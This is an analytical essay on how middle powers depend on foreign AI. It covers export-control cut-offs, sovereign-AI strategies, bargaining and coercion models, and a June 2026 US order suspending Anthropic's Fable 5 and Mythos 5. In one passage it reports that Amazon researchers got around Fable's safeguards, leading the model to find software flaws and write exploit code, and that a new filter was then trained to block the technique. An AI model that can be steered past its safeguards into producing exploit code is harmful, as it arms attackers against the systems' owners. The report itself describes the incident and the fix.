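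On 12 June 2026, under an American export-control order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before letting any foreign person use its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski report that firms which had built these models into their operations had to stop mid-task, without notice and usually without any remedy in their contracts. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. The episode shows that some firms were sensitive to a cut-off, but it is weak evidence of how vulnerable they were, because it lasted less than three weeks and covered only two models.

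The measured effects are mostly below 10 per cent of the affected work, which is only part of an economy, so none of this evidence points to losses near 30 per cent. Premise 2 is therefore doubtful as a description of the recent past. As a forecast, it depends on whether agents take over whole jobs, because that is when the old skills and any easy substitute for the AI would both disappear.

### What a cut-off takes away

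The harm from a cut-off also depends on how the country gets its AI. In the table, the cut-off lasts a year and local staff run any machines inside the country.

| Mode of access | Lost on the first day | Lost after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Remote service | The model and every agent that runs on it | Whatever the best substitute cannot do |
| Foreign model hosted in the country | Updates and technical support | A year of improvements, and replacement chips |
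| Open-weight model | Nothing | New versions, if the developer stops publishing them, and replacement chips |

A country that uses AI through a remote service has high sensitivity, and its vulnerability depends on the alternatives it can get. Hosting the model at home or using open weights removes most of the sensitivity. Even so, by Merali's estimate, after a year without updates the country's workers would need about 9 per cent more time for a task than their competitors abroad.

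It matters whether local staff run the data centre. If an American company operates it, Washington can order the company to shut the model down, even if the building is in another country. Similarly, *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that laws requiring firms to store data inside the country don't prevent a foreign company from managing that data.

Singh and Sengupta also warn that a government can gradually lose control of its AI. A ministry may start with a model it fully controls, then accept updates from abroad, connect the model to a foreign translation service and let its own engineers leave. After a few years it has the weights but cannot check, repair or retrain the model without outside help. An open-weight model protects a country against being cut off only if the country keeps people who can run it.

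### Three test cases

A translation agency in Porto spends a fifth of its budget on an American model. Its software works with any model, and it tests two alternatives every month. If the developer tripled the price, the agency would switch to another model within a day, so it hardly depends on that developer despite using its model heavily.

Dependence on the United States is a separate matter, since one order from Washington could cut the agency off from all three models if the alternatives are also American. Marciniak adds that models from different developers may run on the same company's cloud or chips, so customers have less choice than they seem to. Running a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers would protect the agency from both problems, at least until the computers needed replacing. Any claim that someone depends on foreign AI should therefore specify whether access could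 be lost through the developer, the cloud company or the government with authority over them.

A hospital group is in nearly the opposite position. AI makes up only 1 per cent of its costs, but one foreign model sorts incoming patients, drafts discharge letters and schedules the operating theatres. Suppose the group loses half of this AI capacity. If s is 0.1 in the first weeks, it treats 18 per cent fewer patients. If s has risen to 0.5 a year later, after staff have retrained and engineers have connected another model, it treats only 1 per cent fewer, so by the measure of vulnerability the group barely depends on its supplier.

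That seems wrong because some losses during the adjustment are permanent. A patient who dies in the third week does not benefit from a recovery in the twelfth month. Baldwin's definition accounts for such losses if the cost of breaking the tie includes everything lost during the adjustment. A figure for vulnerability alone leaves them out, so the short-run figure may matter more for hospitals, power grids and armies.

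The third case is a state that loses access to the newest American model while a hostile neighbour keeps it. The state's cyber defenders switch to an open-weight model exactly as good as the one they had been using, so e = 1 and, by the CES formula, the state has lost nothing. But the neighbour's hackers now have a better model, and more of their attacks succeed. The formula misses this loss because it counts only how much AI the user has, while in a contest AI's usefulness also depends on what the opponent has.

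Baldwin's definition gives a better answer because it compares the state's position with what it would have been if the tie had lasted. In that case the state's defenders would also have had the newer model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the country as harmed twice, because its firms become easier to attack and less productive than competitors that still have access. This harm may not shrink over time as it did for the hospital, because the state's neighbour keeps receiving new models while the state adapts.

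It is less clear how much dependence on foreign AI weakens a country's security today. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful intrusions still result from basic failings, and that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. A state can fix those without a frontier model. Dependence would do much more harm to its security if attackers' models began to break into systems that competent people had kept up to date.

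## How a country can reduce its dependence

Premise 2 would fail if a country could prepare for a cut-off at a reasonable price. Governments call such preparations sovereign AI, meaning policies that give a state more control over the AI it uses, such as building local data centres or domestic models. Almost no country can achieve complete control. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that a country would need its own minerals, energy, chips, networks, models and trained staff. But most countries could manage with much less. For example, a hospital needs a model that keeps working, even if better ones exist elsewhere.

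### Building a frontier model

The most ambitious route is for a group of allied democracies to build a competitive frontier model. In a June 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Leicht guessed that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and use about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. He expected each six months of delay to add another $100 billion.

The group could afford $125 billion a year. Five American technology companies will probably spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Brookings. Leicht still thinks finance ministries would refuse, because the project would have no obvious customers and Washington could cripple it. It would need American chips and, at least at first, American coding agents, which now do much of the engineering at the leading developers. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom might also prefer to rely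 on their good relations with Washington.

Existing national programmes are far smaller. Japan's Noetra, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested, is developing models for robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, or 1 per cent of Leicht's number, though Rubin chips are more powerful than Blackwell ones. South Korea supports several competing groups of companies. Eight Korean models made Epoch AI's list of notable models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. Such programmes train people who can build and repair models, whom a country would need after a cut-off. But Noetra's chips are American, so Washington can still restrict its supply.

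A cheaper plan is for a country to stay a few months behind the frontier and publish its models' weights. Leicht objects that a follower doing all its own research would spend nearly as much as the leader on a worse product, while one that copied would need continued access to the leader's models. He adds that if a few months' lead makes the United States dominant, following would not reduce that dominance. This is a good reply to someone worried about relative decline, but a country worried about being cut off could keep its ministries running on a four-month-old model. It would still have to decide whether to pay for its own when Chinese developers give theirs away.

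### Running open-weight models at home

Near-frontier Chinese models are so cheap to obtain that Brookings sees less reason for a country to build another general-purpose model. The main expense is the machines and staff needed to run them.

The earlier CES example, with a 5 per cent cost share and s = 0.5, shows roughly when that expense is worthwhile. Losing half the AI supply for a year reduces output by 4.8 per cent, but by only 1.2 per cent if local machines can replace 30 per cent of the usual supply. If the machines stand idle in normal times and cost 1 per cent of output a year (an invented figure), they are worth buying only if the chance of such a cut-off is above 28 per cent a year. If they do useful work every day and cost only 0.1 per cent of output more than the foreign service, a 3 per cent chance is enough to justify them. A country that wants a fallback should therefore use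 it for some of its everyday work.

Germany has begun to build local AI capacity. Deutsche Telekom opened its Industrial AI Cloud in Munich in February 2026, and DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026) describes it as a move to cut reliance on American providers. The project makes German firms less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud services, but they still depend on American chips because its hardware comes from Nvidia.

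A country can mix suppliers, as Japan does. According to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), Japan uses American chips and cloud services but also invests in Japanese-language models for government work. Chatham House warns that this approach requires skilled staff to make the different suppliers' systems work together, and that buying from rival powers may make all of them suspicious. It suggests setting aside money and agreeing terms with alternative suppliers before a crisis.

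An open-weight fallback is least effective in contests such as cyber defence, where being some months behind can matter. Governments may also refuse to let a Chinese model control a power grid, however cheap the model is. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from a workshop held with Carnegie, says many countries have yet to determine which uses need frontier AI and which need only "good enough" AI. Until they do, they cannot know how large a fallback to buy.

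### Sovereign services from American companies

Many governments buy their sovereign AI from the companies they want to depend on less. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under this label. It found that the products give customers more control over data and computing but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the seller.

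| Type of cloud | Who runs it | Example | What remains foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud with extra controls | The American company | Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | The operator, which must obey American law |
| Partner-run cloud | A local company | S3NS in France, controlled by Thales | Google's technology |
| Disconnected cloud | Local staff with security clearance | Google Distributed Cloud | New versions of the software |

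These arrangements protect against different things. A customer of Microsoft's service can keep the encryption keys, which stops Microsoft from reading the data but doesn't stop it from closing the service. Microsoft and Amazon promise to go to court to fight any order to suspend their European services, and Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an implicit admission that American orders can apply to those services. A partner-run cloud should keep running on the first day of a cut-off, since the staff work for a French company, but it would lose Google's updates.

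Nvidia reportedly gets about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue, from sovereign AI. OpenAI had agreements with 18 countries by June 2026. It adapts its models to local languages and often helps finance local data centres, but customers cannot inspect or modify the models.

Customers do benefit, since government records stay in the country and some local developers get access to advanced chips for the first time. The study relies on public descriptions of the companies' main products, so it is better evidence of who owns and runs the systems than of what would happen to them if the US government issued an order affecting them.

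### Trading data centres for access

Leicht prefers that a country hosting American data centres ask for something in return. American developers are short of computing capacity, and their data centres face local opposition in the United States. A country that could get a gigawatt of capacity running within one or two years could ask for "access parity", a promise that any model on sale in the United States will also be on sale in the host country. Leicht would have the country sign with the developer rather than the American government, which might reopen a deal over something unrelated, as it did when it brought food safety standards into talks on a technology agreement with the United Kingdom. The developer would then have a reason to lobby Washington for an exemption from any export restriction.

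Leicht says no such deal had included guaranteed access by June 2026. Chatham House says the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme, won substantial concessions. Leicht thinks the country could not ask for much, because even getting permission to import the chips was hard. OpenAI partly withdrew from a project in Norway, which Microsoft took over, and shelved one in the United Kingdom, citing energy prices and copyright rules.

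Access parity protects a country better against a developer's commercial decisions than against the American government, because no private contract overrides an export-control order. Leicht calls the June 2026 export order a red herring because Americans lost access too, so parity survived. But a developer that could quickly check users' nationality would have cut off only foreigners.

### Counter-leverage at chokepoints

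Counter-leverage is a dependent state's ability to harm its supplier in return. It usually comes from a chokepoint, a stage in a supply network that few control and others cannot easily bypass. ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and South Korea's memory chips are the main examples in AI. Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider chokepoints valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the scenarios where AI threatens middle powers most.

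Cutting off supplies of these things would be serious but slow to take effect. If the Netherlands blocked exports of ASML's machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they have, at least until those needed servicing. A halt in memory shipments would be felt sooner because new AI chips need memory. Neither would stop a model that is already running, whereas the US government can end access to a remote service in a day. A country relying on this kind of retaliation might therefore endure months of losses before its supplier suffered much, unless it also had a fallback.

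A country that holds a chokepoint in the AI supply chain may not fully control it. American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. Stanford FSI adds that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because customers will then look for other suppliers. This is less of a worry for the Netherlands than for a country offering cheap electricity, because no other company makes an equivalent to ASML's most advanced machines.

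New chokepoints are hard to create on purpose. TSMC has been operating since 1987, and Chatham House says it is unclear which companies will matter as much in the 2030s. A country can also lose a promising company before its value is clear, as the United Kingdom did when Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million. Vietnam hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 per cent in ten years, according to the Bennett School (2026). That would bring income but little leverage, because most customers would have other suppliers.

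Several countries could combine their chokepoints. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, summarises Judith Dada's proposal that the Dutch, South Koreans, Japanese, Canadians, Norwegians and others negotiate together for access to American AI. Leicht describes a possible deal in which such a group keeps supplying the United States with chipmaking equipment and buys some of the chips in return. The arrangement is fragile because Washington could offer any one member a better deal for leaving.

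### Pooling and modular sovereignty

In September 2026 Brookings proposed a less confrontational form of cooperation it calls modular sovereignty. Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would share whatever is too expensive for one country, such as large training runs, computing capacity and testing, but each would keep control of its own applications. Countries would get access in proportion to what they contributed, and major spending would need a supermajority, so no single member could block it.

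The coalition would concentrate on AI for hospitals, railways, power grids and similar systems, where buyers care about who operates the technology as well as its price. Brookings thinks the coalition would lose if it competed on price with China, which accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024. Factories could use federated training to help train shared models without handing over their raw data.

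Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a project to build European data and cloud infrastructure. Airbus had money, customers with binding orders and a company responsible for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X had a standards association and little capital, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. The EU's planned AI "gigafactories" have money but are moving slowly. In July 2026, 17 months after announcing them, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven, with up to €10 billion of public funding. The first should open around mid-2028.

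Modular sovereignty would need several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings acknowledges that the most plausible public sources would provide only tens of billions. It hopes government purchasing can fill much of the gap. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year, so 0.5 per cent of that would match the gigafactories' entire public funding. Promised orders would also help suppliers borrow. But a hospital that has to buy from the coalition may pay more or get a worse system.

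Washington may also object. A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, told countries in an American-led supply-chain pact not to join "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. Brookings advises members to avoid a confrontation by not using their chokepoints as threats. The Americans would know about the chokepoints anyway, and members lose little by holding back until Washington cuts something off.

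Companies have started working together without such a coalition. ASML led a $2 billion funding round for the French developer Mistral in September 2025, and Fortune (2026) treats a deal between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha as part of a middle-power counterweight to the United States and China.

### Leicht against Caffarra

Leicht wants middle powers to tie their industries closely to American developers. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, he argues that developers may stop serving a country with no profitable sector that uses their AI. The developers also need partners, for example to test a medicine that an AI system suggests and to build the factory that makes it. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Dean Ball argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

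In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) attacks a later version of this plan. As Caffarra summarises it, American developers would supply the models, Europeans would supply industrial data and expertise, and each side would need the other too much to exploit it. Caffarra replies that the Europeans would end up dependent on the Americans in their factories as well as in the cloud.

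The disagreement is mostly about bargaining power, which depends on what each side could earn without the other. In the simplest bargaining model, each side gets that amount plus half of what they gain by cooperating. Suppose a manufacturer and an AI developer can earn 100 together, while the manufacturer could earn 60 with another AI model and the developer 10 from another customer. Cooperation adds 30, so the manufacturer gets 75 and the developer 25. Once the manufacturer has rebuilt its processes around the developer's AI model, switching is so expensive that the manufacturer could earn only 20 elsewhere. Cooperation now adds 70, so the manufacturer gets 55 in the next negotiation.

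Leicht answers that the developer gets locked in too. If it has invested so much in the partnership that it would lose 30 by leaving, its alternative falls from 10 to −30, and the manufacturer gets 75 again. So integration does not always weaken the manufacturer's bargaining position, but a developer with customers all over the world is unlikely to depend on one factory as much as that factory depends on its model. European manufacturers would do better if they bargained together, which is one reason Caffarra's complaint that "middle power" is the wrong label for Europe matters. An essay published by the IMF (2026) similarly argues that France or Germany alone may fit the label, but Europe as a whole does not.

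In a second essay, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), Caffarra points to Europe's experience with search engines and app stores. European companies built businesses on these American platforms expecting fair terms, and two app stores ended up with power over two million apps. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because an app store stands between a company and its customers, while a factory using an American model can still sell its machines to anyone. Caffarra also argues that long-term contracts become unenforceable as circumstances change, and questions whether trade secrets and prices would stay inside the factory.

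Better evidence could settle much of this. It would help to know how long a factory takes to change models and whether developers use what they learn in one factory to serve its competitors. The most important thing to know is how much better frontier models are than others at industrial work. Siemens and several machine-tool makers, including Trumpf and Renishaw, are pooling data for an industrial model of their own, as *Siemens and Machine Builders Agree on Data Alliance* (2025) reports. If that model does nearly as well as a frontier one, manufacturers can use it instead of accepting poor terms. If it does much worse, companies that refuse American models may lose their customers, and Leicht's plan looks better even if developers take a large share of the gains.

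Caffarra probably has the better argument about bargaining. An AI industry controlled by Europe is a less convincing alternative in the near term, because it would be slow to build and would still run largely on American-designed chips. A manufacturer can get much of the benefit Leicht describes with less risk by keeping its data on its own machines and regularly testing a second model.

### Is sovereign AI wasteful or dangerous?

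Some critics think governments are buying the wrong thing. Quartz reports that the large cloud companies can provide computing capacity faster and more cheaply than governments starting from scratch, partly because they can bargain harder with Nvidia. Tanner and colleagues warn that governments could waste public money, build incompatible national systems, and use AI they control to restrict people's rights. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies its weak points and spreads its purchases among several suppliers and allies. The two institutes behind their study receive donations from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but say donations do not influence its findings.

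Cost is a strong reason not to build everything at home, but a weaker reason not to maintain a modest fallback, because the cheapest supplier is no help if it cuts the country off.

Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, warns that if many countries insist on controlling every part of their AI, they will treat it as a military asset, cooperate less, and create the rivalry they feared. Frazier suggests that governments put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5 per cent, into independent funds for uses such as health care and education. The danger is real for large state-backed programmes with close ties to the armed forces, but it hardly applies to a health service that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

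### Countries with little to bargain with

Most of these routes assume that a country has money, an important industry or something else that the producer states want. A Stanford FSI memo gives India's data and Brazil's energy as examples of what a country might offer for guaranteed access. Iceland, a rich but very small country, traded language data for access to OpenAI's models. The memo does not identify what leverage a country without such assets would have. The United States might offer access in exchange for promises on AI safety, but poorer countries often worry more about jobs and development than about catastrophic risks, and many doubt American assurances.

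They may therefore have to rely on producer states and developers choosing to share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to create it. They give five reasons:

- Technology can help to meet basic needs that are human rights.
- Withholding it wastes a chance to do a great deal of good.
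- Nobody chooses the country they are born in.
- Inventions build on knowledge that people all over the world have created.
- The rules of the world economy are partly responsible for global inequality.

The paper uses the Chamberlens to illustrate the harm secrecy can cause. This family of London surgeons invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them from competitors for more than three generations.

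Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the first reason loses its force once people's basic needs are met, and that few human rights require AI today. They don't specify exactly how to share the benefits, but mention published research and models, free services, provision by governments and international action. Frazier proposes agreements under which countries share AI technology by default and have to justify withholding it. Partners that accept more transparency would get more advanced technology.

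Some of these forms of sharing leave a country more dependent than others. A clinic with free access to a remote model can treat more patients, but only while the developer or a donor keeps paying. If the clinic ran a model with published weights, it would not need their continued support, but it would need its own computer, electricity and somebody to maintain the system. About two billion people lack internet access, so many places would need help with those things first.

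## When a supplier can turn dependence into coercion

Premise 3 is that a supplier can use a country's dependence to coerce it. A coercer makes a demand, threatens harm if the other side refuses, and promises to hold back if it agrees, so refusing to sell is not coercion by itself. A government that keeps a dangerous model at home may do foreign banks and hospitals a lot of harm, but it isn't coercing anyone unless it offers access in return for a concession.

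### Chokepoints and surveillance

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how economic networks give some states power over others. Banks want to join the payment system that other banks already use, so payments end up passing through a few hubs, and internet traffic has followed a similar pattern. A state with legal authority over a hub can pressure everyone who relies on it. It can deny them access, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could see every cell.

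A remote AI service makes a good chokepoint because every request has to reach the developer's servers. Steps milder than a cut-off, such as lower usage limits or a six-month wait for new models, would be easier to pass off as ordinary business decisions.

However, an AI hub's power may be less secure than a payment hub's. A bank needs the network that other banks use, but a hospital can use a model that no other hospital uses. An AI hub would therefore lose much of its power if good models became cheap to build and run.

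The panopticon effect could be strong. A ministry that asks a foreign model to summarise cabinet papers sends those papers to the developer's computers. Encryption can hide a stored file from the company storing it, but a model normally has to work on readable text. The developer may also keep records after the request is finished. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps the data of customers who use that model for 30 days to help investigate attempts to get round its safeguards. This is a reasonable precaution against hackers, but it leaves a store of foreign customers' questions within reach of American courts and agencies.

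A government that wanted to coerce another country could use such records to learn how long that country's fallback would last and which demands it would accept. But the government couldn't both monitor a country and cut off its access for long, because a country without access sends nothing to read. Neither monitoring nor a cutoff works on a model that a country's own staff run on the country's own machines.

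Farrell and Newman add that a state needs legal means to make private companies obey. The United States had seldom made its internet companies cut off foreign users, partly because it lacked such means. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to use export-control law to do this.

### When a threat works

In a simple bargaining model, a supplier's threat to cut off a service works only if the target would lose more from the cut-off than from the concession. Otherwise the target will refuse. The supplier must also gain more from the concession than it would lose by cutting off the service. Otherwise it won't carry out the threat, and a target that knows this will ignore it.

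Suppose the target would lose 30 from a cut-off and 10 from making the concession, so it would rather yield. If the supplier cut it off, the supplier would lose 5 in sales and another 20 as future customers saw what happened and diversified. Its threat is therefore credible only if the concession is worth more than 25 to it.

Whether cutting off a country's access to AI is worthwhile for the supplier depends on what it demands. Suppose a digital tax takes 10 from American companies. Repealing it is worth about 10 to the United States, which is too little to justify a cutoff. Removing Chinese equipment from telephone networks might also cost the country 10, but Washington might value it at 40. On these invented numbers, AI dependence is more useful for extracting security concessions than for extracting money.

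In each row of the table, the concession costs the target 10.

| Situation | Target's loss from a cut-off | Supplier's loss | Value of the concession to the supplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security demand | 30 | 25 | 40 | The target yields |
| Tax demand | 30 | 25 | 10 | The threat is not credible |
| Security demand, and the target has a good fallback | 8 | 25 | 40 | The target refuses |
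| Tax demand, and AI is scarce | 30 | 5 | 10 | The target yields |

In the last row, computing capacity is so scarce that the supplier can sell other buyers whatever it withholds from the target, and few of its customers would leave because the alternatives are not good enough. Its losses fall from 25 to 5, which makes its threats credible even over small matters. If a few producers hold AI that nobody can match, a supplier therefore loses less by coercing a target, and the target also suffers more.

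The model so far assumes that everyone knows these numbers. A target that is unsure may yield to a threat the supplier would never have carried out. If the target thinks refusal would lead to a cut-off with probability p, its expected loss from refusing is 30p, so it yields when p is above one third.

The target also has to believe that yielding will help, so an erratic supplier may frighten its customers but be bad at coercing them. If the supplier might still cut the target off after it yields, with probability q, the expected loss from yielding is 10 + 30q, and the target yields only if p − q is above one third. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, the target refuses even though it thinks refusal will probably lead to a cut-off, because yielding doesn't reduce that risk enough.

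### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that used it for cyber defence. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the company had offered the EU access to Mythos early that month, after weeks of negotiation.

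Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026), and Axios reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so blocking traffic from abroad would not have been enough.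 Because Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's other models stayed available worldwide, so most customers could switch to a slightly older one. A government would have to cut off much more to do serious economic damage.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. They were a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used that rule before to require licences for every foreigner.

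It is also doubtful whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. The customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as a service outside its export rules. Congress was also considering a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests existing law did not clearly cover it. The government could reply that distillation lets a customer copy some of a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak because giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as an export, even though skilled engineers can work backwards from it to the source code.

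A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. But a company facing criminal penalties and a 90-minute deadline will obey an order before challenging it, so even a legally weak order can cut off foreign users for weeks.

#### How serious the danger was

Anthropic said that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter.

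Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Of the three, the State Department is most likely to object that an order will upset allies.

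#### The allies' reactions

Two days after the letter, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, was blunter, writing that a nation dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight" (quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). The French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, concluded in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that hosting American services on French soil might help France negotiate but would not stop Washington from switching them off.

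Just Security also finds the letter ironic in light of a memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump had issued a week earlier. In it, he told agencies to make sure that no company could, without the government's approval, disable an AI system that American forces rely on. Some allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, and they had no such protection.

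#### The way back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered over 100 companies and federal agencies, all American. The decision did not restore access to Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

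Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos still had to wait while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. A few days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington was still deciding which allies could use the models best at hacking.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on releasing future models, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

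The episode shows that the United States can cut off a frontier model almost immediately, and that it will do so to allies. But it did not use the ban to coerce them. The stated aim was security, Washington asked no foreign government for anything, and neither Carney nor Macron could have ended the ban by changing a policy. Anthropic, rather than any foreign government, made promises to get the models back.

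Other governments can still use the interruption to update the numbers in the bargaining model. Washington accepted harm to American users and a leading American company over a danger that many experts thought minor, so it may be more willing to bear losses than its customers had assumed, which raises p. The lack of warning, the changing list of approved users and the right to interrupt access again also raise q, because a country that had agreed to every American request would have lost Fable on the same evening as one that had refused them all.

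### Sorting countries into tiers

A more orderly form of control had nearly taken effect a year earlier. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that sorted countries into three groups. According to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025), eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips without licences, most other countries faced national quotas measured in total computing power, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, faced the tightest restrictions. France and Germany were in the top group, but Portugal and Poland, which are also EU and NATO members, were in the middle one.

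The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It did not cover open-weight models. It would not obviously have covered a foreigner typing questions into Fable, since it restricted exports of the weights themselves.

The framework came closer to coercion than the June letter did, because a country could get more chips by changing its policies. In a fact sheet, the White House offered to double the chip quota of any government that aligned its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with America's. For a country whose quota was too small to meet its needs, such an offer is hard to tell from a threat.

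In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements would have taken effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, complaining that it stifled American innovation. Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. The withdrawal supports the idea that commercial losses restrain the state, since American companies wanted to sell chips to the middle group and the new administration took their side.

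A rule that revives some of the same ideas took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as well as to several groups of countries that had faced such requirements before. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule excludes companies with headquarters in the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release that it wants to stop Chinese companies and others under restrictions from using American chips remotely through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). A Malaysian company now needs Washington's permission to import these chips for its own data centre, while an American company building one in Malaysia may not need it.

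The clearest recent case of a demand with a penalty attached is the draft State Department letter of August 2026. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the letter warned 35 partner nations that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. The penalty was exclusion from the American-led coalition, according to Reuters, as cited in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The demand has the form of coercion, and it concerns relations with China, the kind of security demand that the bargaining model suggests is most worth making. The strength of the threat depends on what coalition members get. A country could ignore exclusion if it only meant missing some meetings, but losing access to new models would be much harder to accept.

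### How often economic pressure works

Economic sanctions are the closest thing to a track record for such threats. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007), the standard study by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg, covers 204 episodes since the First World War. It rates each episode from one to four on how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, and counts it as a success if it scores at least three on both. By this measure 34 per cent succeeded. The rate was 51 per cent for modest demands and between 21 and 31 per cent for larger aims, such as bringing down a government or stopping a military campaign.

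Robert Pape thought even a third was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, or about 4 per cent of all cases. He attributed 18 of the others to military force, found no evidence in eight that the target had conceded, and judged that six were not really economic sanctions and three were unclear. Elliott replied that governments rarely use sanctions alone, so a test that credits sanctions only when nothing else contributed will nearly always find failure.

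Elliott's reply seems fair about AI. Washington would probably combine a threat over AI with tariffs or with hints that its military protection was in doubt, and a minister who gave in to the combination would have lost as much autonomy as one who gave in to the AI threat alone. Pape is more convincing about the cases where armies decided the outcome.

Newer databases cover many more cases. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset lists 1,412 episodes from 1945 to 2005, including threats that nobody carried out. In the Global Sanctions Data Base, whose first version covers 1950 to 2016, the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell. That rate is based largely on what governments said about the results, and governments that impose sanctions have a reason to call them successful.

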